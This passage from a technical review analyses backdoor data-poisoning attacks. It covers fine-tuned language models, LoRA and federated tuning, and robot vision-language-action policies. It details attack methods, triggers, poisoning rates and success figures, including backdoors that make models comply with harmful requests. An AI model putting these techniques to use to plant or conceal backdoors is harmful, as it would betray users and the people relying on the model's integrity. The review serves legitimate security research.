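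A near-constant count is therefore hard to reconcile with a strong conflict that lasts for the whole run, but it is compatible with a brief one, because the second term stops growing once the benign gradient has shrunk. In the language-switching test, the benign gradient was probably small from the start, since GPT-3.5-turbo already answered English questions in English. The result may not carry over to a pretrained model that still has to learn its ordinary task during fine-tuning, because such a model starts with a larger benign gradient.

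The finding also affects how to interpret experiments that vary the poisoning rate. If researchers keep the dataset the same size and cut the rate from 10% to 1%, they also cut the number of poisoned examples to a tenth. If a backdoor fails at 1%, the cause may be the small number of poisoned examples rather than their small share of the dataset.

### When the same number of poisoned examples works less well

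The learning rate also matters. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. This fits the formula, in which the progress from each poisoned example is proportional to the step size, although the number rose by a factor of 4.5 rather than 16.

In the Pythia experiments, packing more poisoned examples into each batch raised the total number needed to install the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. An optimiser such as Adam could contribute to this effect because it rescales updates, so a batch with five times as many poisoned examples need not move the weights five times as far.

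In Llama, twenty poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but not after the harmless data. The more harmless data came first, the more poisoned examples were needed. Direct competition with the harmless gradients can't explain this, because the harmless examples were no longer in the same batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the earlier training moved the weights to a region where the backdoor is harder to learn, but they have no full explanation. When the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 further clean examples erased the backdoor almost completely. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread over the whole run.

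Wan and colleagues found that spreading the poisoned examples over different tasks also matters. They held the number of poisoned examples at 756 and kept the poisoning rate constant. When the examples came from only two tasks, the trigger lowered scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points in an unpoisoned model. When they came from 36 tasks, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points. The model with poisoned examples from only two tasks may have learned to respond to the trigger only in those tasks.

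### The kernel argument about LoRA

Low-rank adapters tend to leave an existing backdoor in place, as Luong and Chen argued, and they may also make a new one harder to install. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compare LoRA with full fine-tuning through a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. Their argument has four steps:

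1. Take the gradient of the model's output, rather than its loss, with respect to the trainable weights. The kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of these gradients for two inputs. It measures how much a small training step on one input can change the output on the other.
2. In a network of infinite width, the kernel depends only on the architecture, the activation functions and the variance of the starting weights, and it stays constant during training. Two training methods can then be compared at the start.
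3. For a layer that receives features h and h′ from the two inputs, full fine-tuning contributes h·h′ to the kernel. LoRA contributes (Ah)·(Ah′), where A is the adapter matrix that starts with random values. If A has r rows and the layer has n input features, the matrix AᵀA has at most r nonzero eigenvalues. With the usual starting variance these are about ⅓, whereas full fine-tuning has n eigenvalues of 1.
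4. LoRA can therefore change the model in fewer independent directions, and less strongly in each. Liang and colleagues infer that a trigger has less room to act separately from the ordinary content, which should hinder backdoors. They also expect the simpler model to cope worse with randomly wrong labels.

In a layer with 1,024 input features and a rank-8 adapter, only eight directions have a nonzero eigenvalue.

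The fourth step is an interpretation rather than a proof, because the kernel doesn't include the labels. In a model with one output, the inner product of two loss gradients is

g·g′ = e e′ K(x, x′)

where e and e′ are the errors on the two inputs. For a clean input and its triggered copy, K is usually positive, so opposite labels give errors of opposite sign and the gradients conflict. A smaller kernel weakens this conflict, but it also weakens the poisoned example's own progress, which is proportional to K(x′, x′). Averaged over random choices of A, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix, so within a layer LoRA shrinks both quantities by the same factor on average. This predicts slower learning in general more clearly than a particular disadvantage for backdoors.

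The assumption of infinite width is also unrealistic. Liang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some fine-tuning of language models stays close to this theory. The theory implies that the variance of A's starting values should affect resistance to random wrong labels, but in their own experiments, changing the variance made almost no difference. They suspect this is because the kernel changed during training.

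### Backdoors and random wrong labels under LoRA

Liang and colleagues ran their main experiments with BERT-large on six binary classification tasks. They measured accuracy and related scores, but not the gradients in their theory.

In the backdoor tests, LoRA scored up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on triggered inputs in tasks such as classifying sentiment and detecting duplicate questions. The two scored about the same on a grammar task. Raising the adapter's rank made the backdoor more effective, as the theory predicts. However, the high-rank adapters were trained with a lower learning rate than the low-rank ones, so rank may not have been the only cause.

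Untargeted poisoning had the opposite result. When Liang and colleagues flipped the labels of randomly chosen training examples, which does not install a backdoor, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning. The gap was small for sentiment classification and larger for detecting duplicate questions, and it widened as they flipped more labels. Raising LoRA's rank reduced the drop in accuracy, so a low rank can protect against backdoors while making untargeted poisoning more harmful.

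Four further backdoor attacks show how much the benefit of LoRA varies. The table gives accuracy on triggered inputs, so a lower figure means a more effective backdoor:

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several trigger words | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| Trigger with correct labels | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Trigger in the instruction | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Writing style as the trigger | 75.3% | 85.5% |

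The clean-label attack had little effect with either full fine-tuning or LoRA, judging by the roughly 93% that unpoisoned models scored in a related test, so LoRA deserves little credit for stopping it. The attack through the instruction succeeded with both methods, and the models put every triggered input in the attacker's class. LoRA made a clear difference only to the two attacks of intermediate strength.

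The difference was also small in a newer generative model. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B at a poisoning rate of 2%, with a trigger meant to make it answer harmful requests. LoRA lowered targeted success from 90.9% to 84.8% for a BadNets-style attack, from 92.9% to 88.9% for one modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, and from 86.9% to 84.8% for a third. All six rates are multiples of 1/99, so there were probably 99 test prompts, and the differences would be two to six prompts.

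A small adapter therefore slows or weakens some backdoors but has enough capacity to learn others. Gu, Fu and colleagues also saw small modules learn a backdoor quickly even though the benign and backdoor gradients opposed each other, but they had poisoned half of the training examples.

### Poisoned data spread over many clients

Federated instruction tuning follows the same scheme as the federated learning in *Neurotoxin*, except that each participant, or client, usually trains only an adapter. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assume that every client is honest and that the poisoned examples reach the clients through public or crowd-sourced datasets, so the attacker does not control the training. They trained LoRA adapters for two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama-2, on question answering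 with ten clients.

When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the targeted success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5%. It was still above 70% when 2% was poisoned, and it levelled off near 95% once the poisoning rate reached 6%.

The attack did much worse when only some clients had poisoned data. When 10% of each affected client's data was poisoned, targeted success was below 1% with one client in ten affected and above 60% with four in ten affected. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, these cases correspond to overall poisoning rates of 1% and 4%. A rate of 2% spread over all clients therefore worked about as well as, or better than, 4% concentrated in four of them. This may be because an affected client's backdoor gradient shrinks as its own adapter learns the trigger, so additional poisoned examples there contribute less.

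Zhao and colleagues explain the attack as a signal that builds up when the server averages the updates. They estimate a backdoor direction v by subtracting the clean clients' average update from the affected clients' average update and scaling the result to length 1. They then split the server's combined update Δ into a part along v and the rest, and define the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio as

BSNR = ‖part of Δ along v‖² / ‖rest of Δ‖²

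If the part along v has length 1 and the rest has length 2, the ratio is 0.25. In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then fell slowly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the model having learned the backdoor, after which triggered examples produce almost no gradient. The peak came earlier when more clients were affected and was highest when about half were. The researchers suggest that above half, too few clean clients remain for a reliable comparison.

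This is the only study here that measured directions in weight space, but it did not test for gradient conflict. The BSNR squares the update's component along v, so movement away from the backdoor counts as much as movement towards it. Suppose the average update has a component along v of −0.3 for clean clients and +0.7 for affected clients. The combined component is −0.2 if one client in ten is affected and +0.2 if half are. If the rest of the update is unchanged, the BSNR is the same in both cases, although the first update moves away from the backdoor. The sign of the clean clients' component would have been more informative, because a negative value would mean that clean training opposes the backdoor.

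### Working triggers and changes in ordinary behaviour

Installing a backdoor can also change how a model behaves without the trigger. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, it complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but the poisoned examples were not the main cause, because the score of a model fine-tuned without them fell to 50%. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 6% to 29% without poisoning and to 39% with it.

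In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a larger test, in which they used simple supervised fine-tuning to make a few hundred backdoored models from six public models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One kind of backdoor stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and another steered the sentiment of its answers. The triggers generally worked, including on datasets not seen in training, and most models showed no sign of the no-refusal backdoor on prompts without a trigger.

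The poisoned models' average accuracy on three common benchmarks barely differed from that of models fine-tuned on clean data. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, their scores ranged from about 7.5 points lower to about 10 points higher. Hughes and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning also changes behaviour on prompts without the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues also added thousands of random tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests. In many models, other tokens also produced high rates of compliance, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the list. The poisoned examples had evidently weakened refusal more generally, which a test on harmful prompts without added tokens can miss. This suggests that the backdoor and the ordinary behaviour share weights, but their gradients need not have conflicted during training, and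 the researchers did not measure the angle between them.

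## Mixed poisoning of robot policies fails in one study and works in another (2025)

In one 2025 study, robot models trained on ordinary and poisoned data together could no longer complete any task. In three others from later that year, much the same procedure produced working backdoors and left the ordinary skill largely intact. The studies also differ in what they trained the robot to do when the trigger appeared. In the first study, one of the two attempts trained it to move randomly.

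### OpenVLA and the LIBERO tasks

Most of these experiments use OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 demonstrations on real robots. At each step it outputs seven numbers. Three change the position of the robot's hand, three change its rotation, and one opens or closes the gripper.

The tasks come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. The backdoor studies use four suites of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. LIBERO-Spatial varies where the objects are, and LIBERO-Object varies which object the robot must pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same places and changes only the instruction. LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, contains longer tasks, such as putting a can of soup and a container of tomato sauce in a basket.

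Models called OpenVLA vary widely in skill. On LIBERO-10, the unpoisoned model completes 53.7% of tasks in one of the studies below and 96.7% in another. The stronger one may be OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant that predicts several steps at once.

### Two baselines that lost every skill

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack designed for vision-language-action models. It is a white-box attack, and its aim is untargeted: the robot should fail whenever the trigger appears. For comparison, they also tried two forms of mixed training:

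- The data-poisoning baseline follows BadNets, but pairs the triggered inputs with a random seven-number action.
- The model-poisoning baseline changes the loss as well. For each of the seven numbers, it trains the model towards whichever extreme value lies further from the correct one, and it gives the clean and poisoned losses equal weight.

Both baselines had a success rate of 0.0% in all four suites, with and without the trigger, for all three triggers (a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick). Without poisoning, the models completed 95% to 98% of the same tasks. This is a collapse, because suppressing only the backdoor would have left the models able to do the ordinary tasks.

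The paper also gives both baselines an attack score of zero, which is easy to misread. The score is

min(1, (1 − S_t/B_t) × S_c/B_c)

where S_t and S_c are the backdoored model's success rates with and without the trigger, and B_t and B_c are the same rates for an unpoisoned model. BadVLA's own attack on LIBERO-10, with the pixel block, had a clean success rate of 95.0% and a triggered success rate of zero, while the unpoisoned model scored 96.7% in both conditions. The score is therefore (1 − 0) × 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%. For the baselines, S_c is zero, so the score is zero whatever the trigger does. It records that the model had no ordinary skill left to disrupt.

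*BadVLA* argues that ordinary poisoning should fail on robots because long tasks dilute small disturbances, vision, language and action are closely entangled in the model, and consistent poisoned demonstrations are hard to produce. The paper doesn't measure gradients. Chen and colleagues later called the obstacle "gradient interference" and designed a framework whose method for separating the gradients depends on what the attacker controls.

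### BadVLA's two stages

BadVLA avoids training on clean and poisoned actions together. It splits the work between two parts of the model:

1. The attacker trains only the perception module, which turns images into features. The loss is the average of ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² − α‖f(x′) − f(x)‖², where f is the module in training, f₀ is a frozen copy of the original, x is a clean input and x′ is the same input with the trigger. The first term keeps clean features where they were. The second, with weight α, pushes triggered features away from them.
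2. The attacker freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean data alone.

Neither stage uses a wrong action label, so no triggered example contradicts a clean one. In the second stage, the clean gradient also can't undo the separation, because the weights that encode it are frozen.

The first stage lowered the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features (not gradients) from 0.98 to 0.21. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98 are still 0.2 apart, so the later layers received some signal from the trigger even before the attack and could in principle have learned to use it.

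With the pixel block, the finished models had clean success rates of 95.0% to 96.7% and failed every triggered trial. Removing parts of the method gave these averages over the four suites:

| Version | Clean success | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| Without the term that separates triggered features | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| Without the term that preserves clean features | 74.2% | 76.5% |
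| Without the second stage | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Separating the features makes the robot fail when the trigger appears, but it doesn't let the attacker choose what the robot does. The policy never learns a response to the trigger. It receives features unlike any in its clean training, and its movements go wrong. In the published trajectories, the arm starts normally and drifts off course as the errors add up. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting such backdoors, shows this on the soup-and-sauce task, where the robot moves away from the objects. *BadVLA* leaves attacks with a specific goal to future work, so its success doesn't show that separating features would be enough for such an attack.

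The backdoor also survived fine-tuning on a different LIBERO suite, with attack scores between 71.2% and 100%. Later training may leave the part of the model that detects the trigger largely unchanged, as with the frozen matrices beneath a LoRA adapter.

### Ordinary poisoning that works

Five months after *BadVLA*, *TabVLA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) installed a backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT by data poisoning alone. The trigger made the robot open its gripper and drop what it was holding. An attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. With a visual trigger, the attack succeeded in about 98% to 100% of trials at poisoning rates as low as 0.31%, and the robot still did its ordinary tasks. Text-only triggers were much less reliable at low poisoning rates.

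Opening the gripper is a small change to the model's behaviour. Six of the seven numbers in a poisoned label are still correct, so clean and poisoned examples train the model towards the same output on those six and differ only on the gripper. BadVLA's random labels replaced all seven numbers.

*AttackVLA*, from November 2025, repeated TabVLA and BadVLA under the same conditions and added a more ambitious attack, BackdoorVLA. TabVLA and BackdoorVLA both use ordinary training on a mixture of demonstrations, 4% poisoned and the rest clean. *AttackVLA* describes this as learning the original and backdoor tasks jointly, the procedure that gave 0.0% in *BadVLA*.

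In *AttackVLA*, TabVLA's average success rate on OpenVLA was 97.0% with a visual trigger, 94.5% with a text trigger and 95.0% with both. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because *AttackVLA* counts a trial as a success if the arm stays still throughout, even though the attack trains the gripper to open. TabVLA's rates were lower on LIBERO-Goal, where some tasks don't require the robot to release anything.

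BackdoorVLA trains the robot to carry out a long sequence of movements that the attacker has chosen. The sequence comes from another demonstration in the same benchmark, and each task has its own. The trigger is an object in the scene, a phrase in the instruction, or both. The table gives OpenVLA's clean success followed by its targeted success:

| Suite | Object only | Phrase only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
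| LIBERO-Object | 98.2%, 98.9% | 96.0%, 100% | 88.0%, 100% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 84.8%, 79.3% | 98.2%, 98.4% | 92.7%, 90.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 94.8%, 5.3% | 91.3%, 100% | 93.2%, 92.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 89.2%, 17.9% | 84.2%, 47.0% | 76.6%, 19.2% |

With both triggers, targeted success averages 75.4%, so a robot model can learn a complicated backdoor from ordinary mixed training. But on LIBERO-Goal, the object alone almost never produced the attacker's sequence, while the robot still completed 94.8% of its ordinary tasks. The same poisoning rate gave 98.9% targeted success on LIBERO-Object, so the rate alone can't explain the failure. Another cause is possibly that every LIBERO-Goal task starts from the same scene. A model trained on that suite has to use the instruction to choose its movements, and may have learned to largely ignore differences between the images.

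*AttackVLA* attributes the poor results on LIBERO-10 to varied tasks with few demonstrations. At a poisoning rate of 4%, only about two of a task's 50 demonstrations are poisoned, and the robot must reproduce a long sequence exactly. Targeted success in this suite rose from 7.8% at a 2% rate to 19.2% at 4% and 49.4% at 10%, which is consistent with a shortage of examples. The other suites didn't improve steadily as the rate rose. On LIBERO-Object, for example, targeted success was 92.0%, 100% and 84.9% at the same three rates.

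Longer training raised targeted success at first, then lowered it. The paper suggests that the model came to rely more on the clean data. The one-step formula doesn't predict this, since the clean gradient should shrink as the model learns the ordinary task. Alternatively, the model may have memorised its few poisoned demonstrations too closely to repeat them from slightly different starting positions.

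The attack also worked on a real robot arm, using another model, π0-fast. Targeted success averaged 50% there and clean success was 60%.

### GoBA's original results

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, introduced GoBA a month before *AttackVLA*. The attacker adds demonstrations in which a box with a toxic-material label stands in the scene. The instruction is unchanged, but the robot picks up the box and puts it down on the right. The attacker has no access to the model or its training. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the results were these:

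| Suite | OpenVLA clean success, before → after poisoning | OpenVLA completes the attacker's task | OpenVLA touches the box but doesn't finish | π0 completes the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 53.7% → 58.9% | 59.6% | 33.0% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.2% → 80.5% | 53.0% | 40.6% | 97.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 88.4% → 92.9% | 63.1% | 35.3% | 98.1% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 84.7% → 86.0% | 57.9% | 39.7% | 95.1% |

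Clean success didn't fall in OpenVLA, and in π0 it fell by at most 0.3 points. OpenVLA's average targeted success was 58.4%, but in another 37% of triggered trials it reached for the box but failed to grasp it or put it in the right place, so it had evidently learned what the trigger meant. Its limited skill at picking things up explains the shortfall better than a gradient that suppressed the backdoor. π0, which is better at the ordinary tasks, completed the attacker's task 97.0% of the time, which supports this explanation.

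By BadVLA's formula, which counts any failure of the instructed task, the same poisoned OpenVLA models have an average score of 99.6%.

GoBA's 53.0% on LIBERO-Goal is also ten times BackdoorVLA's 5.3% with a visual trigger. GoBA had more poisoned demonstrations, and all of them taught the same response. BackdoorVLA taught a different sequence for each task, so one task's poisoned demonstrations helped less with the others. GoBA's trigger is also the object the robot has to pick up, so attending to it helps the model predict the poisoned actions.

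### The effect of random labels

The most obvious difference between the failed baseline and the later attacks is the label. TabVLA always opens the gripper, BackdoorVLA uses one action sequence per task, and GoBA always moves the box, whereas BadVLA's data-poisoning baseline uses random actions. If the attacker draws a new action for each example, no rule can predict it, so the model can only memorise the training examples.

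Unpredictable labels shouldn't by themselves cause a collapse, however. Suppose the random labels are spread evenly over OpenVLA's 256 bins. There are two cases:

- If the model recognises the trigger, the best it can do on a triggered image is to give every bin a probability of 1/256. The robot then moves erratically and fails, which is exactly what an untargeted attacker wants, while its behaviour on clean images needn't change.
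- If the model can't recognise the trigger, the backdoor is suppressed, as it would be behind a frozen encoder that misses the trigger. The robot still does its ordinary task.

Neither case leads to a clean success rate of zero. Random labels can make training noisy, though, which is a different problem from gradient conflict. The gradient for each output depends on the error, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the labelled bin. A clean example that the model predicts with 99% confidence has an error of 0.01. A random label has an expected error of at least 0.996 on any image the model hasn't memorised, about a hundred times as large, and this never shrinks. The gradients from random labels cancel out over many examples but not within a small batch, so large steps could keep moving the weights away from a good solution.

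Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, provide a direct test of the labels. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a smaller robot model, on five tasks with a real arm, using the arm's starting position as the trigger. In one version the poisoned labels were random movements, and in the other each label was the reverse of the correct movement. The averages over the five tasks were:

| Poisoned labels | Clean success | Triggered trials in which the robot failed |
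|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 75.5% | 71.0% |
| Reversed movements | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Random labels lowered clean success by 15 points and attack success by 19 points. Guo and colleagues explain that random movements vary so much that the model treats the poisoned examples as outliers. They count any task failure as a successful attack, so random motion should have worked as well as reversed motion. The 71.0% attack success rate therefore suggests that the model often ignored the trigger and continued its task.

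The experiment supports the idea that unpredictable labels harm both objectives, but the model still completed three quarters of its ordinary tasks. The trigger and the model also differ from BadVLA's, so the size of the effect may be different in BadVLA's setting.

The second baseline is harder to explain this way, because its labels weren't random. Choosing the extreme value furthest from the correct one follows a rule, much like reversing a movement, which SmolVLA learned without trouble. Gradient conflict is a better candidate. When the clean and poisoned losses have equal weight and the cosine between their gradients is −0.4, the clean loss rises if the backdoor gradient is more than 2.5 times as long as the clean one. At a 4% poisoning rate, the backdoor gradient would have to be more than 60 times as long. The baseline also used a squared error for poisoned examples and the usual log-probability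 loss for clean ones, so the two gradients could easily have had very different lengths. Neither gradient was measured, so this remains a guess.

A simpler possibility is that something in the training set-up damaged the models. When Zhou, Tie and colleagues stopped their own attack after its first stage, clean success was also 0.0% in every suite. Conflicting actions can't explain that failure, because the first stage uses no action labels and includes a term meant to preserve clean features. The second stage, which was ten times as long and used only clean data, restored the ordinary skill. The two baselines may have needed similar further training on clean data, or smaller update steps.

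### Other differences between the studies

We can't tell whether the poisoning rate explains the different results, because *BadVLA* doesn't state one for its data-poisoning baseline. The other attacks worked at rates between 0.31% and 10%. A lower rate would more likely have suppressed the backdoor than destroyed the ordinary skill. A very high rate might have caused a collapse, since Guo and colleagues saw ordinary performance begin to suffer above 10%.

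The type of trigger is unlikely to explain the different results. BadVLA's baselines failed with a digital patch and with two physical objects, while TabVLA worked with a digital mark and GoBA worked with a physical object.

Training length and adapter size could both matter. *AttackVLA* trained OpenVLA for 50,000 steps and found that clean and targeted success both rose with the rank of the LoRA adapter. The two stages of BadVLA ran for 33,000 steps in total and used smaller adapters. *BadVLA* doesn't give the training length or adapter size for its baselines. If they were similar to BadVLA's own, the baseline adapters had less capacity for two behaviours, although BadVLA's second stage, which trains on clean data, shows that a small adapter is enough for the ordinary task.

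The two papers' metrics score a collapsed model differently, but that doesn't explain the disagreement. A robot that can do nothing would score 100% on the untargeted success rate used in *AttackVLA* and zero on BadVLA's formula. However, the clean success rate of 0.0% is a failure by either measure, and the models in *AttackVLA* kept most of their ordinary skill.

No experiment in these papers changes only the labels in BadVLA's set-up. Random labels, the weighting of the losses and unstable training could each have contributed to the collapse, so it can't serve as evidence of gradient conflict in ordinary poisoning.

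### Later reproductions of BadVLA and TabVLA

Two papers from 2026 use BadVLA as a baseline for their own attacks. In *State Backdoor*, BadVLA made OpenVLA fail in 80.5% to 88.5% of triggered LIBERO trials, compared with 95% to 100% in the original study. An unpoisoned model already failed 15% to 18% of the ordinary trials. On the real arm, where lighting and viewpoint vary, BadVLA caused failure in 59.1% to 73.5% of triggered trials. In both settings, the poisoned model performed about as well as the unpoisoned one on ordinary trials.

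Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, reproduced BadVLA on SmolVLA with 20% of the demonstrations poisoned, and TabVLA with 2%. They tested 100 single camera frames per dataset and counted a success when the model's first predicted movement was close to the attacker's target:

| Attack | Dataset | Triggered frames that match the target | Clean frames that match the target | Clean tasks completed |
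|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Cube sorting | 38% | 0% | 88% |
| BadVLA | Pick and place | 82% | 0% | 89% |
| TabVLA | Cube sorting | 38% | 14% | 91% |
| TabVLA | Pick and place | 73% | 44% | 86% |

The original BadVLA has no target movement, so this version must differ and may be closer to ordinary poisoning. If so, it is a useful counterexample, because the model completed nearly 90% of its ordinary tasks even though a fifth of its demonstrations were poisoned. The backdoor was unreliable, succeeding less than half as often on one dataset as on the other.

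With TabVLA, 73% of triggered frames matched the target, but so did 44% of clean frames, so the trigger added only 29 percentage points. On cube sorting it added 24. Syeda and Elmahallawy conclude that the attack failed to install the backdoor at this poisoning rate, although Xu and colleagues had reported near-perfect success at a lower one. The two tests differ in the robot model, the data and the measure of success, and 2% of a small dataset can be very few demonstrations. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem when they reran GoBA at a 1% poisoning rate.

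## Gradient conflict measured in a robot policy, and two ways to avoid it (May 2026)

None of the 2025 robot studies measured gradients, so they could not show whether opposed gradients had ruined the failed models. Chen and colleagues measured them in OpenVLA while developing an attack called ATAAT (adaptive threat-aware adversarial tuning). During a failed attack, the benign and backdoor gradients pointed in partly opposite directions. The researchers named this "gradient interference", called it the root cause of failed backdoors in robot models, and designed two attacks meant to keep the gradients at right angles. Both beat the paper's baselines by a wide margin. However, in some of the paper's other runs, the backdoor failed but the model kept its ordinary skill, which is hard to explain if this conflict is supposed to destroy both.

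### The cosine over the adapter's weights

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with a LoRA adapter and tracked the cosine between the benign and backdoor gradients during training, using only the adapter's weights. Their baseline was a version of BadVLA adapted for an attacker who doesn't control the training. With this baseline, the cosine fell quickly at first and, after 400 steps, fluctuated around −0.4, between −0.2 and −0.5. With ATAAT, it stayed near zero or slightly above.

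A steady −0.4 is too far below zero to be chance in a high-dimensional space, and it is also unusual for large models. *PiKE* (2025), a paper on mixing training data, reports that task gradients in large language models are typically aligned or close to orthogonal and rarely conflict. The baseline's curve is therefore good evidence that the two objectives opposed each other in that run.

The curve near zero is weaker evidence that ATAAT separated the objectives. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026), which builds an artificial model of gradient conflict, notes that task gradients become approximately orthogonal in high dimensions. One would also expect a cosine near zero after a model has learned both tasks, because the remaining gradients are then small and come largely from random differences between batches.

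A plausible explanation for the early fall in the baseline's cosine is that a model new to LIBERO first has to learn things that help with both clean and triggered images, such as the camera angle and the usual range of movements. Learning these pulls both gradients in the same direction. Once the model has learned them, mostly the disagreement about triggered images remains.

Chen and colleagues don't report the lengths of the gradients, which the one-step formula also depends on. At their poisoning rate of 5% and a cosine of −0.4, the backdoor loss falls if the backdoor gradient is more than 7.6 times as long as the benign one. Without the actual ratio of the lengths, we can't tell from the cosine whether the conflict was strong enough to stop the backdoor. They also don't say which of ATAAT's two attacks produced the curve near zero.

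### Separating the gradients through the images

The first attack is for a data poisoner. It works by changing the features that the model extracts from poisoned images. Take one layer with input features h, and let e be the error signal that training sends back to the layer's output. The gradient for a single example is the product ehᵀ, so for two examples the cosine between the gradients in that layer is

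cos(e, e′) × cos(h, h′)

If the error signals have a cosine of −0.5 and the features a cosine of 0.8, the gradients have a cosine of −0.4. The attacker can't change the errors much, because the clean and poisoned images must be paired with different actions. But if the features had a cosine of only 0.1, the gradients would have a cosine of −0.05, and the conflict would almost vanish. An adapter's matrices transform the features and errors first, but the same reasoning applies.

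Chen and colleagues therefore add two things to each poisoned image. One is the visible trigger, and the other is a faint perturbation across the image. The attacker can't see the victim's model, so they compute the perturbation on a public image encoder, by default CLIP, which its developers trained to match images with captions. The perturbation has two aims:

- The image's features should resemble the concept that the attacker associates with the target action.
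- The gradients from the poisoned image and a clean image should have a cosine as close to zero as possible.

*Witches' Brew* also steered gradients through small changes to images, but it aimed for a cosine near 1 with the attacker's chosen direction.

The main text defines these gradients at the encoder's feature layer, while the appendix defines them over all the encoder's parameters. Neither definition includes the adapter weights, which the victim trains. The method therefore relies on the victim's encoder responding to the perturbation much as the public encoder does, and on that response reaching the adapter as a distinct set of features. Chen and colleagues assume that the victim freezes the vision encoder, but the victim may choose to train it. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced the model, reports that training the vision encoder gave significantly higher success rates than freezing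 it.

Chen and colleagues describe the perturbation as a catalyst that only training needs. Once the robot is running, they say, the visible trigger is enough. That isn't obvious, since a model trained on images with both cues could learn to depend on the perturbation instead. They removed each cue in turn on LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks:

| Poisoned images contain | Clean success | Targeted success |
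|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger and perturbation | 89.4% | 84.7% |
| Visible trigger only | 88.1% | 3.2% |
| Perturbation only | 89.9% | 0.5% |

The perturbation alone does not work as a trigger. The paper doesn't say whether the simulated test images included the perturbation, so the table doesn't show whether a model trained with both cues still responds without it. Photographs of a real arm show the visible trigger working on its own, but Chen and colleagues give no success rates for those trials.

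### Storing the backdoor in rarely active neurons

The second attack is white-box. The attacker starts with a model that already does its ordinary tasks, runs clean data through it and records how strongly each neuron responds. Neurons whose average response falls below a threshold count as dormant. The attacker then trains on poisoned examples alone and updates only the dormant neurons' weights, about 1.8% of the trainable weights. Dormant neurons are more common in deeper layers (3.2%) than in shallow ones (0.5%).

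In *Neurotoxin*, the attacker likewise avoided weights that benign training changes heavily, but identified them from recent benign updates instead of neuron activity.

Two vectors are orthogonal if no position is nonzero in both. The benign and backdoor gradients would therefore be orthogonal if the benign task used only the frozen weights and the backdoor used only the dormant ones. Chen and colleagues write that the mask therefore preserves the model's benign abilities "perfectly", without further training on clean data.

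Their results don't support this. On LIBERO-Spatial, the attacked model had a clean success rate of 78.1%, compared with 91.5% for the benign model and 88.8% for the data-poisoning attack, which has no such guarantee.

Even when the active weights are frozen, the model's output still depends on the weights that change. If a neuron that is silent on clean images is trained to fire when the trigger appears, it may also start to fire a little on clean images, because clean and triggered images are nearly the same. A silent neuron can also have a nonzero benign gradient. In SiLU, a smooth activation function common in language models, a neuron with an input of zero has an output of zero but a slope of one half, so even a small change to its incoming weights affects the output.

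The 13-point loss therefore shows that orthogonality is not enough to protect the ordinary task. Gradient conflict during joint training can't have caused the loss, because this attack doesn't train on the two objectives together.

### Results against the baselines

In the data-poisoning tests, 5% of the examples carried the trigger. The LIBERO suites typically have 29 to 50 demonstrations per task, so 5% is one to three of them. Each table cell gives clean success, then targeted success.

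| Attacker and attack | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, BadNet | 4.5%, 0.8% | 5.2%, 1.3% |
| Data poisoning, latent poisoning | 13.6%, 10.1% | 14.8%, 9.4% |
| Data poisoning, adapted BadVLA | 17.5%, 13.1% | 16.1%, 12.8% |
| Data poisoning, ATAAT | 88.8%, 83.5% | 90.1%, 85.9% |
| White-box, BadNet | 9.1%, 6.4% | 8.8%, 5.9% |
| White-box, adapted BadVLA | 52.1%, 39.2% | 50.8%, 37.7% |
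| White-box, ATAAT | 78.1%, 72.5% | 79.3%, 74.8% |

ATAAT's white-box attack did worse than its data-poisoning attack. A white-box attacker could also use the data-poisoning method, so the lower figures reflect the chosen technique rather than a limit on what such an attacker can achieve. The abstract's claim of more than 80% targeted success holds only for data poisoning.

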